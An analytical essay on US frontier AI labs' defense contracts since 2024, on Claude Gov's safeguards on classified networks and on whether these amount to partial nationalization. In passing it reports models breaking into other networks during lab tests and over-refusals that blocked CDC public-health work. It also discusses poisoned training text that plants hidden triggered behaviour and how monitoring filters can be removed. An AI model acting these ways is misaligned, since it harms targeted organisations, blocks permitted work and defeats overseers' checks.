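# Frontier AI Labs' National-Security Partnerships Since 2024 as Partial Nationalization

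## What partial nationalization means, and how a commercial model reaches a classified network

Since 2024 the leading American AI developers, mainly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, have become suppliers to the US military and intelligence agencies. These four are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their best-known models are Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. In July 2025 each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense (which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) to build trial AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept reported the agreements in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* after suing for the contract documents. Some of the labs' models now run on classified networks, which are government computer networks for secret information that have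 no connection to the public internet and admit only people with a security clearance.

The US government has more control over AI labs than a customer normally has over its suppliers, because it has legal powers that no other customer has. In early 2026 it used some of those powers against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Episodes like this have led people to revive the term "nationalization" to describe the relationship, even though the government has neither bought nor seized a lab.

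### Nationalization and its weaker forms

Strictly, nationalization means that a state takes ownership and control of a private business. The United States does this rarely, and mostly in emergencies. For example, the Treasury held a majority of General Motors after its 2009 bankruptcy and later sold its shares. Partial nationalization, a looser term, means that the state gains some of an owner's control while the company stays in private hands.

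Much of the recent argument goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to be a decisive military technology. He argues that a private lab could not keep China from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence, and that competing companies would be tempted to skip safety work that a single project could slow down to do. The project would not need to be what he calls "literal nationalization". The labs might have roughly the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or they might join the government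 and the big cloud companies in a joint venture, after a merger that was "voluntary" in name. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

*Soft Nationalization*, an essay that the research group Convergence Analysis published later in 2024, rejects the idea of a single great national project. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI labs were tightly bound up with the rest of their business. The essay argues that a takeover would bring lawsuits, wreck shareholder value and perhaps end the country's technical lead. Its alternative is a gradual accumulation of policy levers, which it sorts into thirteen groups, including government oversight, limits on customers and uses, personnel rules and share purchases. In reply to a reader, one of its authors distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it, and said the government probably wants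 only certain kinds of control, chiefly over cybersecurity, weapons and what reaches China.

That reader fairly objected that the legal and financial obstacles look large only while the government regards AI as a fairly normal technology. Officials who became truly alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around them, and the result might effectively be full nationalization. Nothing since 2024 has tested this, because no such crisis has happened.

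By mid-2026 the question had become less speculative. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum and describes three stages on the way to it. In the first, the state gains visibility through reporting duties and tests of new models. In the second, conditional permission, officials have a say over risky releases and who may use them. The third, operational integration, involves classified development work, dependence on defense contracts, and government priority for chips and power. The article concludes that soft nationalization is already underway in the United States, and that the contest is over authority much more than ownership.

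If joint projects and routine oversight count as soft nationalization, then the term also covers every aircraft maker and most banks, and it doesn't set AI labs apart from them. A stricter test is to ask who now makes the decisions that an owner would normally make. The levers and stages in this literature reduce to six such questions.

| Question | An ordinary large customer | Control of the kind an owner has |
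|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | Holds no stake | Holds shares, or a special share with a veto |
| Who decides what it builds? | Orders products and pays for custom versions | Directs the lab's research, or compels work it has refused |
| Who gets access? | Gets the access it pays for | Decides when, and whether, other customers may have a model |
| Who can forbid a use? | Bargains over the seller's terms, or buys elsewhere | Overrides the seller's terms |
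| Who employs the key people? | Asks for vetted staff on its own projects | Hires, vets or restricts the lab's researchers in general |
| Who sets the safety rules? | Sets standards for what it buys | Sets the rules for everything the lab makes |

The answers can differ from one question to the next. A government might own nothing and still decide which uses a lab may forbid, or own a tenth of the shares and never interfere. Even government ownership is less remote than it was in 2024. The Cairo Review notes that President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs in June 2026, and that the government already holds part of the chipmaker Intel. The safety row needs the most careful reading, because regulators set safety rules for cars and medicines without nationalizing the companies that make them. A rule that one company accepts under private pressure is therefore stronger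 evidence of partial nationalization than a statute that binds all companies, which is weak evidence.

### From a commercial product to a classified network

The fullest public account of how a lab's model reaches the military is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department. It covers only Anthropic's route, and other labs' routes may differ in detail. For the technical parts, the court relied on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut.

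A company that wants to support classified projects needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, at the right grade. The US government grades its secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage their disclosure would do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, even though Anthropic's usage restrictions were already in force.

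Language models run in data centers, usually a cloud provider's, and the government authorizes cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may handle. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies across the civilian government, and its top grade is "High." The Defense Department has its own scale, called Impact Levels. In June 2025 Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the court describes as the highest certification for unclassified and "controlled unclassified" (sensitive but not secret) information. That is enough for an unclassified system such as GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Defense Department staff access to commercial models. Handling secret data requires a further authorization, Impact Level 6.

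Labs seldom deliver models directly to the soldiers or analysts who use them. The court found that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Defense Department or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main military contract. The department had been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national-security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, three months before Claude received its own cloud authorization. The steps therefore need not come in a fixed order, presumably because a partner's platform can have its own approvals. These partners were also the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defense work, so another company stands between the lab and the people its terms are meant to govern.

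Before anyone uses a new model operationally, the cloud provider and the Defense Department test it. They check its security, give it prompts that mimic real tasks, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests. Each new version goes through the same process because a deployed Claude model is static and cannot be patched. It has to be replaced with a complete new model, which Anthropic must train and the government must approve again.

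In the last step, the model is used by staff who hold personal clearances and need the information involved. Anthropic cannot see their prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A company that cannot detect a breach of its prohibitions is less able to enforce them.

### Training, monitoring and contract terms

A lab can limit what its model does in three places, and the court's description of commercial Claude covers all of them.

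One limit comes from training. Developers train a model to follow certain values, which often leads it to refuse requests. A model that has learned to refuse questions about growing a dangerous pathogen will refuse them whether they come from a prankster or a government epidemiologist. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Limits of this kind apply wherever the model is deployed, including on classified networks, unless the lab trains a different version.

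Software separate from the model monitors its traffic and may intervene. On the commercial service, for example, a filter can detect in real time what looks like an attempt to write malware and block the answer. This works only for whoever runs the filter and reads its output. Claude Gov still has a reduced form of monitoring, but Anthropic does not see the results.

Contract terms are the third place. Anthropic's policy for defense customers has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court calls this "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means. If an agency fed Americans' location records to Claude in bulk, the policy would not stop the model from processing them. If Anthropic found out, its remedy would be to complain or sue.

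The three limits differ in how the government can remove them. Contract terms can be removed with a signature. The host can turn off a monitoring filter or never install it. Removing limits trained into the model takes further training, and for a closed commercial model the lab's own engineers normally have to do it. The legal problems raised by compelling a lab therefore depend on which limit the government is trying to remove.

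### What the Defense Production Act permits

The usual candidate for such compulsion is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III funds the expansion of production through loans, guarantees and purchases. Title VII contains definitions and assorted powers, including one to gather information. The Biden administration used that power to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

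The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The present Act therefore lets the government direct a company's output but not take the company itself.

How far the Defense Production Act reaches into an AI lab became a practical question in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes routine priority orders from the other powers in Title I. Priority orders would put the government first in line for the same Claude that everyone else buys, which nobody disputed. The powers to force a company to accept a contract, and to allocate its goods and services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks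 necessary, are broader on paper. But presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, and courts have rarely had to decide what it covers.

Suppose the government wants Claude without the contractual restrictions but doesn't ask for changes to the model itself. Officials could argue that they are ordering an existing product on new terms, and cite the Act's broad wording on conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the product, that it doesn't offer anyone Claude without them, and that the Act does not clearly let the government order a product its maker does not supply. A regulation under the Act gives Anthropic some support. By default, a firm may reject an order for an item it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is conclusive but that the Act's wording slightly favors the government.

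Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a model with its safety training stripped out looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts have grown wary of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. Free-speech law also hasn't settled whether training a model is expression that the state may not dictate. Rozenshtein's nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute.

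The Congressional Research Service notes a condition that is hard to apply to software. Before using Title I, the president must find that the material in question is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious disruption to the civilian market. A lab can copy a model at almost no cost, so it is hard to call the model scarce. The computing power to run it is more limited, and a government lawyer would presumably base the argument for scarcity on that.

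These powers lapsed for some weeks in late 2025 and were due to end again on September 30, 2026. A draft funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contained a section to extend them, and early that September a stopgap funding law took effect that runs to December 11, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The stopgap probably kept the Act in force. Use of Title I now depends mainly on the president's own judgment of what national defense requires. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

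The Act can have an effect before a court settles any of this. Refusing an order can be a crime, so a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for urgent relief. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth only needed the threat to be believable enough to change what Anthropic did.

### The end of the labs' own bans

These questions rarely came up before 2024 because the labs' own rules kept them out of much military work. OpenAI listed "military and warfare" among its prohibited uses until it deleted the phrase in January 2024. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google adopted principles that excluded surveillance and technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. It dropped those exclusions in February 2025.

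US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic kept its general usage policy for the public but wrote looser terms for these agencies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 those terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

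The Intercept presents the policy changes at OpenAI and Google as a retreat from the companies' earlier public commitments, which is hard to dispute given the wording of the old policies. The changes are much weaker evidence of state control, because defense contracts were a growing market and the companies had their own reasons to want a share. Hegseth's threat to compel a lab also came two years after OpenAI's change and one year after Google's.

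## The prototype agreements of July 2025 with four labs

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose job is to speed up the military's use of data and AI, made the agreements with the four labs. OpenAI received the first on June 16, 2025, and CDAO (2025) announced all four together on July 14.

### Terms and money

Each deal is a prototype agreement, a contract for building and testing a trial system. These agreements are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, and a successful prototype can lead to a much larger contract. An OpenAI spokesperson described its project as "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

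The department committed far less than the $200 million ceiling on each agreement. An award notice in HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, shows an initial $1,999,998 for OpenAI. By March 31, 2026, the total had grown by one dollar. HigherGov also has a notice for Anthropic with the same initial sum, and others for Google and AIQ Phase LLC. xAI apparently contracts through AIQ Phase, since that company's award number comes directly after Anthropic's and the terms match. The database may miss money that the department spent under classified or separate agreements, so the totals could be higher. But on this evidence, the prototype agreements did not make any lab financially dependent on the military.

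The stated length of the agreements varies. The notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, about a year after the awards, while Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. The department has since moved the end date of OpenAI's agreement from June 2026 to June 2027.

### What the department and the labs announced

CDAO said it wanted to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of only answering questions. The department was already giving staff access to general-purpose models by other routes, including an Army platform and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software for intelligence and targeting, which has commercial models built in. Chatbot access therefore can't have been the main thing the department wanted from the new agreements. CDAO said it wanted the labs' "technology and talent," and it expected the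 companies to learn more about national-security needs in return.

Officials did not say which missions the work would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A year earlier, CDAO had listed "warfighting" uses for another of its AI programs, including command and control, weapons development, autonomous systems and cyber operations, as well as more routine work such as logistics.

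OpenAI (2025) described its agreement in terms of improving health care for service members and their families, making sense of purchasing data, and cyber defense. The department's notice for the same award referred to "warfighting and enterprise domains," and a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that OpenAI's talent was needed to increase "Joint Force lethality." Someone who read only the company's announcement would have missed most of the military purpose. OpenAI also said that every use must follow its usage policies, which at the time prohibited using its tools to develop or use weapons.

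Anthropic described the work more directly. It planned to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data," meaning models trained further on the department's own material, and to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. It too mentioned strict usage policies. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) mostly listed infrastructure, such as Google's AI chips, its data centers and a product for running AI agents. xAI (2025) offered custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances, and models that would soon run in classified settings. Neither Google's announcement nor xAI's mentioned any limit on military use.

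The xAI award drew the most criticism, because Grok had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" shortly before it. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth what work xAI would do and who would answer for any failures. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said the award "came out of nowhere" when officials had been considering other companies for months. The database entry for AIQ Phase lists the award as fully and openly competed. The entry doesn't show how xAI entered the competition, and one unnamed former official's account is weak evidence that anything improper happened.

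### The contracts released to The Intercept

The public had little beyond the announcements until September 2026, when The Intercept published its account of more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the original agreements with all four labs and some later amendments.

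Some doubt hangs over the set. The request was for final, signed contracts only, and none of the released pages carries a draft label, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Yet the department and OpenAI say that documents asking for models with "minimal refusal rates" were drafts released by mistake. If so, the department's own records officers could not reliably tell a draft from a contract. The Intercept does not report any dispute over the clauses that all four agreements share, and those are the ones that matter most here. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

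Under the agreements, the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." All four agreements also contain a two-way "information sharing" provision.

The department could give the labs test datasets built around military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces. The labs would provide their best models, comment on the department's AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Under its agreement, Google was to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI" and brief officials, in classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI.

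Much of the remaining work is teaching and joint practice. The labs were to give presentations at technical meetings, and Google was to lead several seminars on "responsible AI." Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join military staff in tabletop exercises, talking through an imagined crisis and deciding what they would do. The department hoped these exchanges would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

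Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the labs' engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The released wording shows close collaboration on intelligence and autonomous systems, but it is weaker evidence of what the systems were for, since "autonomous systems" could mean anything from an armed drone to a program that sorts supply requests. Goodfriend also argues that signing such contracts casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later said they would insist on. Signing does show that they were willing to work close to those limits, but a company can work on autonomous systems and still refuse to let one choose whom to kill.

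The government blacked out large parts of the documents, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. As the project went on, amendments added new deliverables (items a company must hand over), but their descriptions are blacked out. The released pages include OpenAI's classified-network agreement but not those of the other labs, which The Intercept was still waiting for in September 2026.

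### Labs as forecasters of their own risks

One clause calls for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which the companies would predict what could go wrong with future AI models, including their own. The contracts cite the labs' expertise and their "clear vision of the next wave" of the technology as the reason. With their help, the department hoped to avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks in time. Anthropic had advertised its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" when it announced its agreement. Such forecasting resembles the work of a lab's safety staff, who test models for danger and write safety policy, so the military was paying partly for that expertise.

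Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to the arrangement. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that decisions with "life-or-death consequences" should rest on independent assessment. In her view, the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and emphasized risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such labs were fit to help build guardrails.

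The reasoning behind the contracts is sound where it concerns what the labs know. A lab knows what its unreleased models can do months before anyone else, and outside testers can't forecast from a model they have never seen. The break-ins are also consistent with this, since outsiders learned of them from the companies' disclosures, although the companies had evidently failed to prevent them.

But superior knowledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A supplier hoping for a production contract has a reason to play down faults that might jeopardize the sale, and to play up foreign rivals' progress so that its product seems more urgently needed. The forecasts would be useful alongside the department's own testing but much more worrying as a replacement for it, and the released text doesn't make clear which the department intended.

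### How the department tested the models

Soon after the July awards, DefenseScoop asked CDAO how it had checked that the four companies' models were safe for military use. A defense official replied by email that the department would "assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping. The official said the department was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and would comply with security policies and executive orders, but declined to say more (DefenseScoop, *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

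Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's predecessor, thought this a missed opportunity. He would have liked the official to say that the department would work closely with the four companies on testing. When he ran the center, he said, he kept sensitive details from reporters but felt he owed the public some account of how it tested AI. He argued that using a model operationally requires confidence in it, which has to come from both the companies' own results and the government's own tests. He did not claim that the department had done no testing.

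Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights. The other three labs did not respond when asked whether they had handed theirs over. Whether the government has the weights matters more to the question of partial nationalization than the dollar figures do, because with them it could run and retrain a model without the lab's help.

Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these four awards did, and that the published test results suggested the models would fall short of normal standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts may not need such checks, but thought that a program for "critical national security challenges" did. In her view, even a trial can do harm. If a lab fine-tunes a model on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.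 An adversary could also plant harmful text on the web, where a lab might collect it for training, giving the model hidden behavior that appears only in certain situations.

The department's answer partly addresses this concern. Signing an agreement to build a prototype is not deploying it, so it is reasonable to assess the risks during the project, provided that someone finishes the assessment before soldiers rely on the prototype. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the court later found that each new version of Claude goes through tests before operational use, so it is unlikely that Claude went entirely untested. But the test results are not public, and the finding is little evidence of how the department tested the other three labs' models.

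Khlaaf saw another sign of haste in the cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons under realistic conditions and advises on whether they work. On May 27, 2025, three weeks before OpenAI's award, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant functions not required by law, and said the change would save more than $300 million a year. The order cut the staff by just over half, from 94, of whom 82 were civilians, according to Military Times (2025).

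In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the remaining staff said they had more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know well. They said this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO counted 89 authorized civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

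The cut is good evidence that the department became less able to check its weapons independently, but it is less clearly connected to the AI agreements. Hegseth's memo does not mention AI, the military services have their own test teams, and it is unclear whether this office would ever have reviewed the labs' prototypes. Both decisions reflect a preference for speed. Hegseth wanted new systems to reach troops "rapidly," and CDAO said its awards showed that buying could "move at the speed of emerging technology."

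### More than a software purchase

The agreements gave the department more than the license, support and perhaps custom version that a software customer usually gets. The labs' experts would also advise on its strategy, teach its staff, rehearse crises with them and warn the department about future models. The closest comparison is a research contract with an established weapons maker, combined with a consulting job. The military routinely discusses threats and future needs with weapons makers, but such exchanges were new for firms whose main customers are office workers and programmers.

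In most respects, the released terms still made the department a customer rather than an owner. It gained no shares and, as far as the public terms show, no power to decide who else could use a model. OpenAI and Anthropic said their usage policies still applied. The labs also entered the agreements willingly and seemed pleased to announce them.

The clearest exception is the purpose of the briefings on missions and threats, which were to "inform development / release of technologies." An owner would decide what a lab builds and when to release it. Informing those decisions is much weaker than making them, and the phrase may refer only to military prototypes. Still, the briefings gave the department a regular chance to tell the labs what it wanted from their next models.

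The labs also influenced the military, which listened to their views on how it should adopt the labs' own products and which risks it should worry about. Khlaaf complains that AI labs are taking over decisions about risk. She is describing private companies acquiring part of the state's role, which is nearly the reverse of nationalization, and that described the relationship in the summer of 2025 at least as well as partial nationalization did.

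The form of the agreements gave the department more flexibility later. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. Two parties can rewrite a contract without a public debate, and here the government could then redact the revised version. During talks over amending these agreements, the department pressed Anthropic to drop two of its usage restrictions.

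## Claude Gov: which safeguards remain on a classified network

The department had been using Claude Gov for about half a year when those talks began in the fall of 2025. Anthropic had already loosened the model in several ways before the dispute over the last two restrictions. The effectiveness of those two restrictions depended on which other safeguards remained in and around the model.

Most of the technical evidence that the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted came from sworn statements by two Anthropic employees, its chief science officer and its head of public sector. These statements are weaker evidence than an outside inspection of the systems would be. But the government did not rebut them, although it had a strong incentive to, and its lawyers relied on Anthropic's description of the testing for part of their own argument.

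### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on June 6, 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) describes models built on feedback from government agencies for work such as strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Compared with ordinary Claude, they are better at reading defense documents and cybersecurity data, and at languages and dialects that matter to intelligence work. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information."

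That last change loosens a safeguard. Standard Claude models may refuse to work on classified material because of their usual guardrails, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit against the department. Presumably they do so because a member of the public who pastes in a document stamped "Secret" has probably got hold of a leak. An intelligence analyst reads such documents all day and needs a model that will work with them.

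It is harder to tell how far the loosening went. The 2025 announcement mentions only classified information. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov more broadly, as less likely to refuse requests that would be off limits to civilians, including work on military operations. The broader description is probably right, because a company that sells itself on safety is unlikely to exaggerate how much it relaxed its own model. Anthropic did have a motive to stress its flexibility in the complaint, however, because it was answering the charge that its rules got in the military's way. None of these documents gives refusal rates or lists the subjects affected.

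Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. If any of those tests give higher scores for refusals on military or classified subjects, Anthropic must have judged Claude Gov's results by a different standard, which it didn't explain in the announcement.

The intended users also changed quickly. In June 2025 Anthropic limited Claude Gov to people working in classified environments. Two months later it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches, including Congress and the courts. Anthropic was now offering a version it had relaxed for cleared analysts to much more ordinary offices. The agency ended the agreement after President Trump banned Anthropic in February 2026.

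Anthropic cut back the monitoring more sharply than the training. Unlike the filters on the commercial service, the software on Claude Gov cannot block an answer and only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the court did not identify who can. They are useful as an audit trail only if someone, such as a security officer at the agency, reviews them.

The usage policy is looser too, since it allows foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's civilian policy prohibits exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and watching people without their consent, and either ban would rule out much of what an intelligence agency does. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy.

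Anthropic therefore had to rely mainly on its contract to prevent the two uses it still prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though it had no technical means of enforcing the contract.

### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

Commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and this is the best documented case for giving officials their own version. Anthropic was still describing the problem as almost resolved in an email it sent to the department during the contract talks, in December 2025 or later.

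The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, but the court was not persuaded. It found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

The government had a fair point behind the accusation. A private company's training choices had held up public-health work, and the agency depended on that company and its partners to fix the problem. An agency with urgent work could reasonably want a model whose refusals someone had checked against its needs in advance.

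But the episode is poor evidence against contractual restrictions, though it was used that way in the dispute. Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions caused the refusals. The CDC had trouble because it was using a model trained for the general public, which would have refused just as often under a contract with no restrictions.

### One forbidden request in both versions

Suppose an official has bought phone-location records for everyone in an American city and asks Claude to name everyone who attended three particular protests. This would presumably count as mass surveillance of Americans, which both versions of Anthropic's terms prohibit.

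| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model may refuse | The model may refuse, though Anthropic has made it more willing in some areas |
| Monitoring | Software may flag the request to Anthropic, and sometimes block it | Software records a risk score, blocks nothing and sends Anthropic nothing |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can cut the customer off | Anthropic can complain or sue, if it ever finds out |

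Neither version is certain to stop the official. Someone who left out the word "protest" and asked which phones had been at three sets of coordinates would seem to be doing routine data work. On the commercial service, however, Anthropic might still notice a pattern after the model has answered and act on it. In a statement of February 26, 2026, Anthropic said it had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and shut down state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. It could not do either without being able to see the traffic.

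With Claude Gov, the official and anyone at the agency who read the risk scores would know about the request. Anthropic would have to hear about it from someone, such as a whistleblower, a journalist or an employee of a partner company.

Asking questions through such channels can hurt a supplier. An Anthropic executive once commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and the department took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The court could not tell whether the executive's concern was about ethics, law or the model's ability to do the job. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. The department still listed the comment among its reasons for calling Anthropic a national-security risk. Suppliers that cannot see how their products are used will probably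 ask less often if they may suffer for asking.

### After delivery

Once Claude Gov is running on a classified network, its behavior is fixed, because using the model does not change its weights. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrongly assumed otherwise in a March 2026 memo, which warned that the model could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

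Anthropic can't change the model from outside the classified network. The company told the appeals court that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and cannot operate the software that monitors the model.

Fixing a fault in Claude Gov is slow because each fix requires a complete new model and another round of testing. A model's behavior is spread across its weights, so engineers cannot correct it by rewriting a few lines of code, as they usually can in ordinary software. If Anthropic learned that Claude Gov regularly mistranslated a phrase in some dialect, analysts would keep getting the wrong translation until the new model arrived, unless someone warned them.

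Anthropic's safety staff can shape Claude Gov before delivery through training and their own tests, and can respond to the department's feedback. They cannot withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous, but the department can reject an update and keep the old model.

The department gained control over the safeguards that work while the model is in use, which the lab controls on its commercial service. But running its own copy of the model does not give the department ownership or control of the lab. Secrecy alone explains most of the arrangement, since no military would want a company to be able to read its secret prompts or switch off a tool in the middle of an operation.

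Anthropic could in theory still influence operations through how it trains a new model. The government's lawyers eventually made this their main technical argument, claiming that Anthropic might hide a change in a future version before handing it over. The court replied that the government had offered no evidence that the department's own tests would miss such a change. The department had also audited the Anthropic technology it already had and did not claim to have found tampering.

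That ruling is sound on the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the tests catch everything. Anthropic explains in its complaint that Claude can give two different answers to the same prompt because it picks its words by sampling from probabilities. Testers can estimate how often a common failure occurs, but they may never see a rare one. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the same doubt applies to any model that replaces it.

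In the second lawsuit, Michael also told the appeals court that Anthropic could affect its models after delivery as well as before, and mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that any such engineers would have only the access the department gave them and would work under its supervision. Anthropic has a much stronger case than Michael on remote control, but its answer about the engineers amounts to saying that the department must supervise the people it lets in, which is true of every contractor. The judges in the two lawsuits disagreed about how much Anthropic can change. In September 2026 the appeals court upheld the department's blacklisting of the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

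Anthropic has cleared engineers because it spent years qualifying for secret work. It began building the infrastructure and partnerships for that work in 2023, and in November 2024 it announced that it would bring Claude to intelligence and defense agencies with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. The 18-month vetting that produced its Top Secret facility clearance also led to clearances for individual staff. The vetting assessed whether the company and its people could be trusted with secrets, so it is little evidence of how a model will behave. The staff clearances are relevant to whether the department really thought Anthropic was a saboteur, because, according to Anthropic's complaint, they were still in place on March 9, 2026, days after Hegseth had formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

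### Claude in the Iran war

On the afternoon of February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours the United States was bombing Iran, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using Claude. It did so for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios," according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

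Hegseth's ban allowed this, although The Intercept describes it as happening despite the ban. Trump gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth, in announcing the ban, told Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Anthropic had already offered to help with an orderly handover, so the threat may have changed nothing. Still, it is unusual for a government to declare a supplier a danger to national security and demand on the same day that it keep supplying a military at war.

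The phase-out ran somewhat past its six months. On September 11, officials were still preparing to move the department's classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

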